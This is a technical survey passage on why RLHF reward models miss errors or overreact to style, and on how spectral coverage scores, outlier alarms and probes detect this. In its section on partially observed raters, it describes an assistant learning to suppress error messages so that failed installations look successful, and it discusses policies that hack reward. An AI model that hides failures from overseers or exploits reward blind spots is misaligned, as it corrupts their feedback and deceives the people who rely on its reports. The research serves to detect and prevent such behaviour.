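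Swapping the question is a better test, because every solution is then wrong for the question shown. A reward model that compares the solution with the question should no longer be able to pick out the solutions that were right for the original question. Both Llama models lost this ability completely, so they do use the question. Skywork 1.5B kept about half of its small gain from selection, although a difference of one point may be noise. Its scores also changed more when Xu and colleagues altered the numbers in the question than when they deleted the question, and neither change would affect the scores of a model that ignored the question. The Qwen process reward model that Tiwari and colleagues tested with unrelated questions is a better example of a model that ignores the question.

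*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes reward models' neglect of the prompt to the usual training method, which widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses without regard to the prompt. The paper splits the reward into a part that depends only on the response and a part that also depends on the prompt. If the chosen responses in the preference data are usually better written, whatever the prompt, the response-only part can predict most of the labels alone.

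Reward models can also change their scores in response to prompt details that shouldn't matter. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gave identical responses systematically higher scores when the prompt's demographic detail was white or male. A constant shift is harmless in training, but this shift also depended on which version of the prompt the response was originally written for, and that dependence does affect training.

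A swapped question is usually so different from the original that even a crude check for shared vocabulary would detect the swap. *Poolwise* (2026) describes a finer test that also scores each response under similar prompts, related tasks and paraphrases of the original prompt. A reward model that tracks relevance should score the response lower under a related task but not under a paraphrase.

### Subtle errors against attractive style

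RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether style can outweigh a subtle error. Each pair has a correct answer and one with a small mistake, both written in several styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. In the hard set, the correct answer has the plainer style.

Liu and colleagues tested their eight reward models on this hard set. On chat prompts, seven of them scored the correct answer higher only 16.5% to 32.6% of the time. The eighth, the 3-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model, did so 55.0% of the time.

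The models rank these pairs incorrectly overall, but that doesn't show they are blind to the errors. If the reward is r = a·c + b·p, with c for correctness and p for polish as before, the plain correct answer loses whenever b times its disadvantage in polish exceeds a times its advantage in correctness. This can happen when a is zero, which means the model is blind to correctness, but also when a is positive and b is large. Comparing correct and incorrect answers written in the same style would distinguish the two cases. Both cases are harmful for a policy in training if adding formatting is easier than getting the facts right.

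The models' weaknesses also vary by subject. On the hard mathematics pairs, the two InternLM2 models reached 67.9% and 69.7%, while GRM, RM-Mistral, FsfairX and Skywork 8B got between 30.9% and 39.2%. Skywork 8B, though good at recognizing off-topic answers, is poor at preferring correct mathematics written in a plain style.

### Factual errors and explicit instructions

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder format, in which a reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so developers are less likely to have tuned their models to them.

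In the factuality part, the bad responses contain errors such as the claim that Test cricket has a "bat-smacking bonus". The 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored between 67.4% and 87.2%, so even the best failed to pick the accurate response on about one prompt in eight. The same models did better at rejecting off-topic responses, scoring between 80.5% and 98.4%.

The leading reward models did far worse on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". For each prompt, the reward model has to pick the only one of four responses that obeys the instruction. All four come from the same language model so that their quality is otherwise similar. The leading models scored between 35.0% and 66.3%. Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, and two built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model each got 31.9% (51 of 160 prompts), barely above the 25%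 expected from guessing.

Language models used as judges have some of the same gaps. When Malik and colleagues had such judges rate each of four responses from 1 to 10, the judges often gave several the same rating. A good and a bad response with the same rating have a score gap of zero, although a coarse scale may hide a difference that a direct comparison would reveal. Malik and colleagues therefore also had the judges pick the best of the four, and reported whichever method worked better for each model. Among the 21 leading models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest mathematics score (89.8%) but the lowest score on off-topic responses (80.5%). Its factuality score was 75.5%, below that of several much smaller reward models.

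### Why natural errors are harder to detect

Some of the inaccurate responses in the factuality part come from language models answering normally, and others come from models that Malik and colleagues told to include subtle errors. Reward models did worse on test sets built from the natural errors than on those built from the deliberate ones, but the researchers report no figures for the difference and didn't test why it occurs.

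A plausible explanation is that a model told to insert an error departs from what it would normally write. The resulting text may be slightly odd, like the invented cricket bonus, and a reward model built from a language model can detect the oddity even if it hasn't learned the rules of cricket. A natural error is text that was likely under a language model. If the reward model's base model learned from similar text, the same error may be likely under it too, and the reward model may not score it lower. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

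RewardHackBench seems to show the opposite, since naturally occurring flaws were among the easiest to detect, at 88% to 95% accuracy. But those pairs come from a general test of instruction following, and their flaws needn't be subtle or involve factual errors. How hard a flaw is to detect probably depends on whether the reward model's base model would make the same mistake, and the flaw occurring naturally is only a rough sign of that.

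This matters for policy training because a policy's errors are mostly natural, at least at first, so a test made of inserted errors will overstate how well the reward model catches those the policy makes. The problem is worst when the policy and the reward model share a base model, as they often do.

### Rewording the same content

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how much confidence a reward model loses when the form of the text changes. It applies ten changes to pairs from RM-Bench, each meant to preserve the meaning. Five affect the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five affect the responses, such as synonyms, translation or added formatting. Confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model assigns to the better response. The effect size for each change is the average fall in confidence divided by the standard deviation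 of that fall across pairs.

On chat prompts, swapping in synonyms significantly reduced confidence in 20 of the 26 models, and translation did in 22. Some effects even differed in direction between models. Expanding the responses lowered SOLAR's confidence (effect size 0.77) but raised that of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model (−0.38). Models were much more stable on mathematics and code.

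Most of this is evidence of false sensitivity, because rewording changes the score gap even though the content stays the same. It is evidence of blindness only where rewording removes the gap, because the original gap must then have come from the wording. Zang and colleagues report standardized falls in confidence but not the remaining gaps, so we can't identify those cases from their results.

They also trained two policies against each of ten of the models, one on ordinary data and one on altered prompts and responses. The more a reward model's confidence had fallen in the audit, the worse the policy trained on altered data did against the one trained on ordinary data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This probably overstates the general relationship, because they chose five low-risk and five high-risk models and none in between.

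### Could the way the pairs were written explain the failures?

One objection to all these results is that a rewrite may change more than the intended feature. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to rewrite movie reviews so that they no longer began with a vowel, a feature that should have no effect on reward. In one review full of typing errors, GPT-4o also corrected the errors, and the review's score from FsfairX rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A direct comparison of the two scores would attribute the increase to the change in the first letter.

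Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the text a second time to restore the initial vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. A comparison of the two rewrites correctly shows no effect, because neither contains the typing errors. The method works if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the reward separately from the feature of interest. Using this method, they found that several reward models' apparent preference for long answers may be mostly an artifact of comparing average scores for long and short responses.

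The legal part of RewardHackBench is open to this objection because GPT-5-mini rewrote the flawed answers but not the good ones. If a reward model favors GPT-5-mini's prose, every flawed answer gets a higher score, which could push accuracy below 50% even if the model is blind to the flaw.

A general bonus for GPT-5-mini's writing can't explain GRM's results, because GRM scored 100% on the reversed burden of proof and 98.6% on answers replaced by legal disclaimers, and GPT-5-mini wrote those flawed answers too. GRM may still be rewarding whatever GPT-5-mini put in place of the caveats, since the answers without caveats are as long as the originals. Having GPT-5-mini restore the caveats and then comparing GRM's scores for the two versions would help settle this.

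People can also dispute the quality labels. In one category of RewardHackBench, the answer labeled worse reaches the same legal conclusion in heavier legal jargon. A reward model that ignores this difference is wrong only if the reader wants plain language. Some LLMBar pairs were also designed by hand to mislead, so the accuracies show that a weakness exists but not how often it would affect ordinary use.

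Poor pairs also can't fully account for differences between models, since all eight scored the same text. If the off-topic answers were good, Skywork 8B would not have scored above 90% on these pairs. Its developers might have tuned it to them, since they are also in the original RewardBench, but an earlier version scored 96.2% on the new off-topic responses in RewardBench 2.

### Models miss different things

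Model size doesn't explain most of these differences. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model averaged 79.9% on RewardHackBench, while a 3-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 82.8%. No model is best in every category, either. The same InternLM2 model scored 98.4% on marking down invented court cases but only 61.4% on missing legal elements.

Training data explains part of the variation. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter base, Tulu 3, on two collections of preference pairs. Their best model trained on the Tulu collection scored 74.3% on factuality and 71.3% on off-topic responses. With the Skywork collection, factuality fell to 62.9% while the off-topic score rose to 93.7%. Training on both gave 73.3% and 88.9%, close to the better score on each measure. All three reward models share a base model, so its capabilities can't explain why one misses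 errors that another detects.

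## What the preference data never tested, and how spectral methods find it

Training the same base model on the Tulu and Skywork collections produced different weaknesses, so some blindness must come from the preference pairs. If the compared responses hardly differ in some feature, training can't determine how much that feature should count, and it lies along an untested direction. If the responses do differ in the feature but the raters' choices don't depend on it, it lies along a tested but ignored direction. In both cases, the reward model can end up giving the feature a weight near zero. Spectral methods, which examine the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, can detect untested directions, but they mostly miss those that were tested and ignored.

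### Where the loss is flat

Suppose developers hold the transformer fixed and train only the reward head w. For each of n preference pairs, let z be the hidden state of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The covariance matrix of these differences, without subtracting their mean, is

C = (1/n) · (z₁z₁ᵀ + … + zₙzₙᵀ).

An eigenvector v of C is a direction in the hidden space. Its eigenvalue is the average of (v·z)² over the pairs, which measures how much the compared responses differ along v. If the eigenvalue is zero, then v·z = 0 for every pair, and adding any multiple of v to w leaves every score gap, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun state the general rule that pairwise comparisons can identify only the directions of the weight vector that affect reward differences.

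*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a minimal example. Two responses have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so the first weight cancels out of the comparison. This is harmless while a policy chooses between these two responses, but if the policy produces a response with features (5, 0), its score includes five times a weight that no comparison constrained.

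Initialization and weight decay determine the weight along v. The gradient of the loss on each pair is a multiple of the difference vector z, which has no component along v, so plain gradient descent never changes that weight. The reward-learning algorithm in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) has this property because each update adds a weighted sum of difference vectors. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, including the weight along v, but it can be slow. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay coefficient of 0.01, the common form of decay multiplies each weight by 1 − 10⁻⁷ per step, leaving 99.9% of the initial weight along v after 10,000 steps. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so it can also change the weight along v, but the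 change doesn't reflect any preference the raters expressed in that direction.

If the weight on v ends at zero and true value varies along v, the reward model has a blind direction. If a weight of 0.02 is left over instead, each unit of movement along v adds 0.02 to the reward, regardless of how true value changes. This is false sensitivity unless the sign happens to be right. The effect is tiny next to ordinary score gaps, but it can still matter in policy training when β is low.

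Exact zeros are certain when there are fewer pairs than dimensions. With 1,000 pairs and a 4,096-dimensional hidden state, at least 3,096 directions have an eigenvalue of zero. Larger datasets usually have small eigenvalues instead, and Zhu and colleagues show what these cost. If the true reward is linear in the features, then with high probability

(ŵ − w*)ᵀ C (ŵ − w*) ≤ K · (d + log(1/δ)) / n,

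where ŵ is the fitted weight vector, w* the true one, d the dimension, δ the probability that the bound fails and K a constant that depends on the range of rewards. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the bound on the error is proportional to 1/√λ. An eigenvalue 100 times smaller makes it ten times looser, and at zero there is no bound at all.

If an eigenvalue is zero, collecting more pairs of the same kind won't raise it. Checking accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source won't reveal the problem, because those pairs don't differ in that direction either. Zhu and colleagues prove that poor coverage can also harm the policy, using a constructed problem with four possible responses. In that problem, the policy that maximizes the fitted reward falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. A pessimistic policy, which maximizes the lowest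 reward consistent with the data, has a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the next comparison should be the pair of responses whose difference the existing data cover worst.

Some statistical guarantees exclude this problem by assumption. Liu, Lu and Sun derive confidence intervals for learned rewards, but their proof requires the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix much like C to be positive. These intervals can reflect uncertainty about directions the data cover thinly, but the theory doesn't apply if any direction is untested.

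When developers train the transformer too, C describes only the head's part of the problem. The equivalent of v is then a change to all the network's parameters that leaves every score gap in the data the same. Some evidence that such changes can matter comes from policies. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) starts from a well-behaved policy on a small racetrack, where the proxy reward gives 3 points for entering an arrow tile clockwise and the true return is net clockwise progress. The method changes the policy's parameters step by step along directions in which the objective is flat. The three final policies that behaved most differently from the original still earned a similar reward but made no net progress. The paper does not apply the method to a reward model.

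### Untested trades between features

An untested direction may be a combination of features that no one would think to name. In the earlier example, true value is V = 2c + p, where c is correctness and p is polish. Suppose the differences in c and in p each have variance 1 across the preference pairs, with correlation ρ. The eigenvectors of C are then "more of both", with eigenvalue 1 + ρ, and "more correctness, less polish", with eigenvalue 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.8 the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, so the error bound is three times as wide for trading one feature for the other as for changing them together.

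At ρ = 1, two responses always differ in polish by the same amount as they differ in correctness, so the eigenvalue for trades is zero. The raters' choices determine only the sum of the two weights, which is 3, so the rewards 3c, 2c + p and 3p predict every choice equally well. Gradient descent starting from zero weights converges to 1.5c + 1.5p.

This reward model would pass an audit that edits one feature at a time, because adding a unit of either correctness or polish raises the reward by 1.5. But trading one unit of correctness for one unit of polish leaves the reward unchanged and lowers the true value by 1. This trade is the model's blind direction, and an audit would find it only by changing both features in the same edit.

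### When raters don't respond to a difference

A simple approximation shows how a tested but ignored direction differs from an untested one. Let κ be the strength of weight decay, and let m be the average of v·z, which is how much more of v the chosen responses have than the rejected ones. For small score gaps, 1 − σ(w·z) is about 1/2 − (w·z)/4. Setting the gradient of the loss plus decay to zero then gives the weight along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ:

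weight = 2m / (λ + 8κ).

Along an untested direction, λ is zero, so m must be zero too. Along a direction that was tested and ignored, λ can be large, but m is zero because the chosen responses have no more of the feature than the rejected ones. The formula gives a weight of zero in both cases.

The two cases differ in how strongly the data support a weight of zero. Suppose that 10,000 pairs each contain one response with a correct date and one with a wrong date, that the two differ by one unit along v, and that the raters never check dates. The standard error of the weight is roughly 2/√(nλ), or 0.02, so the data appear to establish that the right weight is within about 0.04 of zero. Another 90,000 pairs from the same raters would narrow that to about 0.013, but the reward model would still be blind to wrong dates. If all the responses had agreed on the date, the standard error would have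 been infinite.

Raters may fail to respond to a difference because they can't see it or because they don't value it. If they don't value it, whether the reward model has a fault depends on whose judgment defines true value, as it did for warmth. Raters may also value the difference in opposite ways. If half of them prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, m is zero for length even though every rater cares about it.

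We can tell these situations apart for a given edit by measuring the change in score, w·Δh, and how much z varies along Δh in the preference data.

| | Pairs vary along the edit | Pairs barely vary along the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Score responds | The raters' choices set the weight | The weight is left over from initialization |
| Score doesn't respond | Tested but ignored | Untested, with a weight near zero |

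The *HARVE* paper reports a version of the first measurement, but not the second, for answers that omit part of a legal test. Either origin could therefore explain why the scores from RM-Mistral and FsfairX hardly change when that part is missing.

### Raters who see only part of the outcome

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes raters who can't see everything an AI system did. In one example, an assistant installs Nvidia's graphics drivers and CUDA software, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the installation failed and the assistant hid the errors, or the assistant never tried it. A rater who thinks hidden failures are unlikely prefers this silent log to one with an error message, so training on the rater's choices teaches the assistant to hide errors.

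In their model, a rater who sees a log forms a belief about what happened and judges the expected return under that belief. Let G be the vector of true returns for every possible course of events, and let B be the matrix whose rows are the rater's beliefs after seeing each log. The rater's choices depend on G only through the product BG. Standard RLHF doesn't model these beliefs and learns how good each outcome looks. If two courses of events always leave the same log, they get the same learned return, even if their true returns are very different.

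Lang and colleagues prove that even if developers knew B exactly and had unlimited comparisons, the choices would determine G only up to a constant and a vector in the set ker B ∩ im Γ, which they call the ambiguity. The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change to the returns that B maps to zero, and such a change leaves all the rater's expectations the same. The matrix Γ adds up the rewards of individual states into returns, so im Γ contains the returns that some reward function could produce.

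A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the rater considers both cases equally likely, and the true returns are 6 without suppression and 2 with it. The rater's choices then depend only on the average, 4. Returns of 0 without suppression and 8 with it fit every choice equally well, because the changes of −6 and +6 average to zero under the rater's beliefs. A policy trained on those returns would suppress errors every time.

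So the undetermined part is again the kernel of a linear map, but B describes what raters can distinguish, while C describes how the compared responses differ. If the reward model can read the commands but the rater can't, the responses in a pair may differ greatly in error suppression, and C will have a large eigenvalue in that direction. Standard training then learns, with confidence, a weight of zero on error suppression. Only a developer who models the rater's beliefs will discover that the weight is undetermined.

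Modeling those beliefs can help. Lang and colleagues tested two tiny installation tasks in four settings with a simulated rater. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while a version that took the beliefs into account found it in three. The feedback left the return ambiguous in the setting where this version failed and in one where it succeeded, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

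In the other task, installing the Python library NumPy, the ambiguity is zero, so the choices determine the return up to a constant. A further theorem shows that in such cases, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. For real raters, however, developers would have to know what each person concludes from each output. Lang and colleagues note that people don't form beliefs about the full state of a complex system, and suggest modeling people's expectations about the features that matter for reward instead.

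### Scoring how well the data cover a response

The covariance argument leads to a practical detector, which gives each new response a score for how poorly the preference data cover it. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use such a score in a training method called AdvPO. For a response with hidden state h, the uncertainty is

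U = b · √(hᵀA⁻¹h).

Here b sets the width of the confidence region. The matrix A is the sum of hhᵀ over all chosen and rejected responses in the preference data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix (a ridge term) that makes A invertible. Developers calculate A⁻¹ once, so scoring a response takes little extra compute.

Suppose b is 1, the ridge term is 1, and the data have an eigenvalue of 99 in a covered direction and 0 in an untested one. The eigenvalues of A are then 100 and 1. A unit move has an uncertainty of 1/√100 = 0.1 in the covered direction and 1 in the untested one. If the ridge term were 0.01, these values would be about 0.1 and 10. The uncertainty in an untested direction thus depends entirely on the ridge term, which the developer chooses.

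AdvPO trains the policy against the worst reward head that is still plausible given A. This amounts to subtracting b·√(gᵀA⁻¹g) from the average reward, where g is the average hidden state of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses, such as good human-written answers. The penalty grows when all the policy's responses drift the same way along an untested direction, but deviations in opposite directions cancel out in g. AdvPO is therefore less cautious than methods that penalize the uncertainty of each response separately.

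In 2024, Zhang and colleagues first tested the uncertainty score using a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. As they trained a policy against a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the gap between the two models' rewards widened and the score rose. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because any quantity that grows steadily during training would show a similar correlation. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models failed even this test on one of the two datasets.

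They then trained policies on reward models fitted to human preferences and had GPT-4 and people compare the responses. The comparison with PPO that uses the same reference responses is fairer because it removes the effect of those responses.

| AdvPO compared with | Task | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 75% | 7% | 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 55% | 6% | 39% |
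| Ordinary PPO | Anthropic dialogues (HH) | 31% | 49% | 20% |
| PPO with reference responses | Anthropic dialogues (HH) | 35.5% | 39.5% | 25% |

On summaries, much of AdvPO's advantage over ordinary PPO seems to come from the reference responses. A smaller advantage remains when both methods have them.

AdvPO's matrix A also sums over the hidden states themselves, although only the differences within a pair constrain the weights. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so comparing them doesn't test the first feature. The feature still looks covered in A because both responses have it. With 100 such pairs and a negligible ridge term, a unit move along it has an uncertainty of 0.1. The same happens with any feature that varies from prompt to prompt but never within a pair. Building A from the within-pair differences would fix this.

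Using differences wouldn't help with directions that the data tested but raters ignored, because the formula for U contains no labels. The direction with an eigenvalue of 99 has an uncertainty of 0.1 whether raters followed it perfectly or ignored it completely. If raters never checked dates, a policy that starts getting dates wrong stays within the range that the data covers well, so U stays low.

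### Outliers relative to the starting policy

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a similar formula with a different baseline. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a vector s, which training encourages to keep information that predicts the preference labels and to drop the rest. They then measure the Mahalanobis distance

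D = √((s − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where μ and S are the mean and covariance of s for responses from the policy before reinforcement learning. A move of one unit counts as a distance of 1 in a direction where those responses have variance 1, but as 10 where their variance is 0.01. This detects departures from what the starting policy wrote, which may or may not be departures from what the preference data tested.

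Across four language models and fifteen datasets, responses that GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking were clear outliers by this measure, while the trained policies' other responses stayed close to the original ones. If the original vectors follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so developers can flag responses that would be very unlikely under the starting policy. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues propose using a rise in this share as an alarm for stopping a run. They also subtract a multiple of D from the reward to discourage outliers.

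GPT-4 checked for known symptoms, including excessive caution, off-target answers, and wordy or repetitive text. The experiments therefore show that the alarm detects hacking with obvious symptoms, but they provide little evidence about a policy that becomes less accurate without showing them. The alarm is also specific to InfoRM, since outliers in the hidden space of a standard reward model didn't reliably correspond to hacked responses.

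Summing over many dimensions also makes the test insensitive to a shift along just one of them. With 128 dimensions, D² averages 128 for ordinary responses, and the threshold for the most extreme 1% is about 168. A typical response would have to move more than six standard deviations along a single direction to cross it.

Compression creates a further problem for tested but ignored features. It is meant to remove information that doesn't help predict preferences, such as the accuracy of dates if raters never checked them. InfoRM may then give responses with right and wrong dates nearly the same vector, so neither the reward nor D would change.

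### The best-covered directions

The directions in which compared responses differ most are at the other end of the spectrum. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed the eigenvectors of preference differences for 550,000 pairs. They used each of the top 100 as a separate reward head, a method they call Decomposed Reward Models, and compared these heads with a single head trained in the usual way on the same hidden states.

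With hidden states from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, the single head was right on 50.6% of test pairs about user-friendliness, which is chance level. The best of the 100 components was right on 79.8%. For humor and entertainment, the figures were 69.0% and 96.4%. Choosing the best component on the test pairs themselves inflates its accuracy, since each category has only a little over 80 pairs. But if all 100 components gave random, independent answers, the best would reach only about 64%, so selection alone can't explain the gains.

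The hidden states therefore contained information about user-friendliness that the single head did not use. Since the top components have large eigenvalues, lack of variation in the data is an unlikely cause. Opposing preferences across raters or prompts may have canceled out, or the single head may have given other features too much weight.

Principal components can't show which of these happened, because swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a pair changes the sign of z but not zzᵀ. Luo and colleagues argue that the weights learned from preferences tend to align with an eigenvector of C, but their derivation first centers the differences at zero, which removes m, the only term that depends on the raters' choices. Without m, the weight formula above gives zero in every direction. The components are still useful as candidate heads, but someone has to test which of them matter to people.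 The researchers also didn't study the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, where untested directions would be.

### Features that are covered but hard to learn

A reward model can fail to learn a feature even when the data cover it and the labels reward it. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies an idealized reward model whose inputs are lists of d independent, normally distributed numbers. The true reward depends only on u, the input's component along one hidden direction. The inputs vary equally in all directions, so their covariance matrix is the identity and the data test every direction. A two-layer network, which learns from noisy reward values instead of comparisons, still has to find the hidden direction.

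The number of samples this takes depends on the shape of the reward. Each neuron starts in a random direction, almost perpendicular to the hidden one, and turns toward it only if the reward correlates with one of the Hermite polynomials in u, which begin u, u² − 1, u³ − 3u. The information exponent is the degree of the first of these polynomials that has a nonzero correlation with the reward.

The reward −(u⁴ − 6u² + 3) is highest at two intermediate values of u and falls off at both extremes. It is uncorrelated with the first three Hermite polynomials, so its information exponent is 4, and standard methods that rely on correlation need on the order of d³ samples, or about a billion for d = 1,000.

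Higuchi and colleagues show that weighting each training sample by exp(reward/β₁), where β₁ is a temperature developers choose, can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. The weighting brings in powers of the reward, and the square of this reward does correlate with u² − 1. The number of samples needed then grows only in proportion to d, apart from logarithmic factors. It also grows with β₁², so a high temperature removes the advantage, while a temperature that is too low can make the network concentrate on a few misleading samples.

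These counts don't transfer to real reward models, which start from a pretrained transformer rather than random neurons. But the analysis shows that a coverage score can be low for a feature the network has not yet learned to compute.

### Eigenvalues depend on the scale of the hidden state

A small eigenvalue doesn't always indicate an untested direction either. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that an invertible change of coordinates can alter the spectrum of a network's activations without changing its behavior. Suppose we multiply one layer's activations by an invertible matrix G and have the rest of the network first undo the multiplication. The new network computes the same function. Swapping activations between inputs has the same effects, and probes find the same information if the family of probes can absorb G. But depending on G, the covariance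 matrix of the activations can become any other covariance matrix of the same rank.

Dividing a reward head's correctness coordinate by 100 and multiplying its weight by 100 leaves every score the same. But it cuts the coordinate's variance by a factor of 10,000, so correctness could look untested even if the raters' choices had determined its weight precisely. Rescaling can't produce an eigenvalue of exactly zero, though, because it doesn't change the rank.

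Distances that use the inverse covariance avoid part of this problem. If the data have an eigenvalue of 100 along correctness, a unit change has an uncertainty of 1/√100 = 0.1 without a ridge term. After the rescaling, the same change has length 0.01 and the eigenvalue is 0.01, so the uncertainty is still 0.01/√0.01 = 0.1. But with a ridge term of 1, the rescaling lowers the uncertainty from about 0.1 to about 0.01, even though the reward model behaves as before. AdvPO needs the ridge term to score untested directions, so its scores depend on the scale of the hidden state.

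In practice, a network's architecture limits these changes. Li and colleagues point out that normalization layers leave only rotations as exact symmetries, and rotations don't alter eigenvalues. A feature's share of the variance is therefore a well-defined property of a trained model, but developers have to measure separately whether the model still represents the feature and whether the feature affects its output. In Li and colleagues' experiments on policies, further training cut the variance share of some unrewarded information by up to a thousandfold, while most of that information stayed decodable.

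## Probes and interventions: what the reward model encodes and what it uses

Researchers need two measurements to find out how a reward model treats a feature. They use a probe to test whether the hidden state contains the feature. To test whether the score depends on it, they intervene by changing the text or the hidden state and scoring again.

### From contrast pairs to a change in reward

Take hedging as an example. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, built pairs in which one answer states a fact directly and the other first admits to being unsure. With pairs like these, a full test has four steps:

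1. Build many pairs of responses that differ in one feature and as little else as possible.
2. Record the reward model's hidden state for each response and train a probe to tell the two kinds apart, then test it on new prompts.
3. Subtract the average hidden state of the direct answers from that of the hedged ones, and scale the result to length 1. This is the feature's direction, v. Compute its cosine with the head vector w.
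4. Add αv to the hidden state for several values of α and measure how the reward changes.

Adding v just before the head changes the reward by α · ‖w‖ · cos(v, w), so the result of step 4 follows from step 3. With ‖w‖ = 3 and a cosine of 0.3, each unit of α adds 0.9 points. The practical effect depends on how far real hedging moves the hidden state along v. If a hedge typically moves it 2 units, that movement contributes 1.8 points, but a movement of 0.01 units has a negligible effect. Adding v at an earlier layer tests more, because later layers can amplify the vector, cancel it or leave it unused.

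| Can the probe decode the feature? | Does the reward respond? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Encoded and used, though possibly with the wrong sign |
| Yes | No | Encoded but unread |
| No | No | Missing, or stored in a form the probe can't read |
| No | Yes | The probe failed, because the score depends on the feature |

When the probe finds nothing, there may be no usable direction to add, so researchers have to edit the text instead. If a probe succeeds halfway through the network but fails on the final hidden state, the transformer may have computed the feature and then dropped it, and a new head wouldn't recover it.

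Step 3 uses the difference between two averages, not the probe's weights, because the two can point in different directions. Suppose the hidden state has two entries, c + n and n, where c is correctness and n is something unrelated. A probe recovers c by subtracting the second entry from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). If the head is w = (1, 1), raising c by 1 moves the hidden state by (1, 0) and raises the score by 1. Yet the cosine between w and the probe's weights is zero, which wrongly suggests that correctness doesn't affect the score.

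### Six concepts in two reward models

Nadaf's reward-lens, a software library released in April 2026, automates much of this procedure. The table gives its results for six concepts in two 8-billion-parameter reward models, a Skywork model and ArmoRM. The slope is the change in reward per unit of the concept vector.

| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
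| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

ArmoRM's scores are on a much smaller scale than Skywork's, so its small slopes, about 1% of Skywork's or less, don't by themselves show near-blindness. On helpfulness pairs, the average gap between the two responses is 0.08 points for ArmoRM and 6.4 for Skywork. As a fraction of that gap, the helpfulness slope is 0.10 for ArmoRM and 0.13 for Skywork.

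Confidence and hedging are opposites, so their cosines with w should have opposite signs, but in the Skywork column both are positive and nearly equal. Most likely, the example texts for both concepts share something else that the model rewards, such as being better written.

Nadaf also compared scores for edited texts directly. In these comparisons, Skywork gave lower scores to texts with a confident tone or extra length, although the cosines for confidence and verbosity are positive. The comparisons used two pairs for confidence and three for length, so the conflict may be noise. The test for repetition used a single pair and returned an infinite effect size. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per feature.

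### Why the parts that write the reward may not control it

When a reward model has a linear head, linear attribution is a quick way to look for where the model computes its preferences. The final hidden state is the sum of one vector from the input and one from each attention and feed-forward sublayer (64 sublayers in a 32-layer model). The reward is therefore also a sum, and the dot product of each vector with the head's weight vector w gives that vector's contribution.

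Nadaf checked attribution against activation patching, which replaces a sublayer's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one, reruns the rest of the network and measures the change in reward. If attribution identified causes, sublayers with large shares would have large patching effects. The average rank correlation between shares and patching effects was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. For one helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last three feed-forward sublayers had the largest shares (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points) but almost no patching effect, while patching the first feed-forward sublayer changed the reward by 30.31 points.

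Nadaf attributes this to redundancy. Suppose two late sublayers can both write a correctness signal worth 2 points in total, and the second writes only what the first leaves out. Normally the first writes all 2 points and is credited with all of them. If the first is patched, the second writes the 2 points instead, so the reward doesn't change. Early sublayers show the reverse pattern because they may write almost nothing along w, but every later sublayer uses their output.

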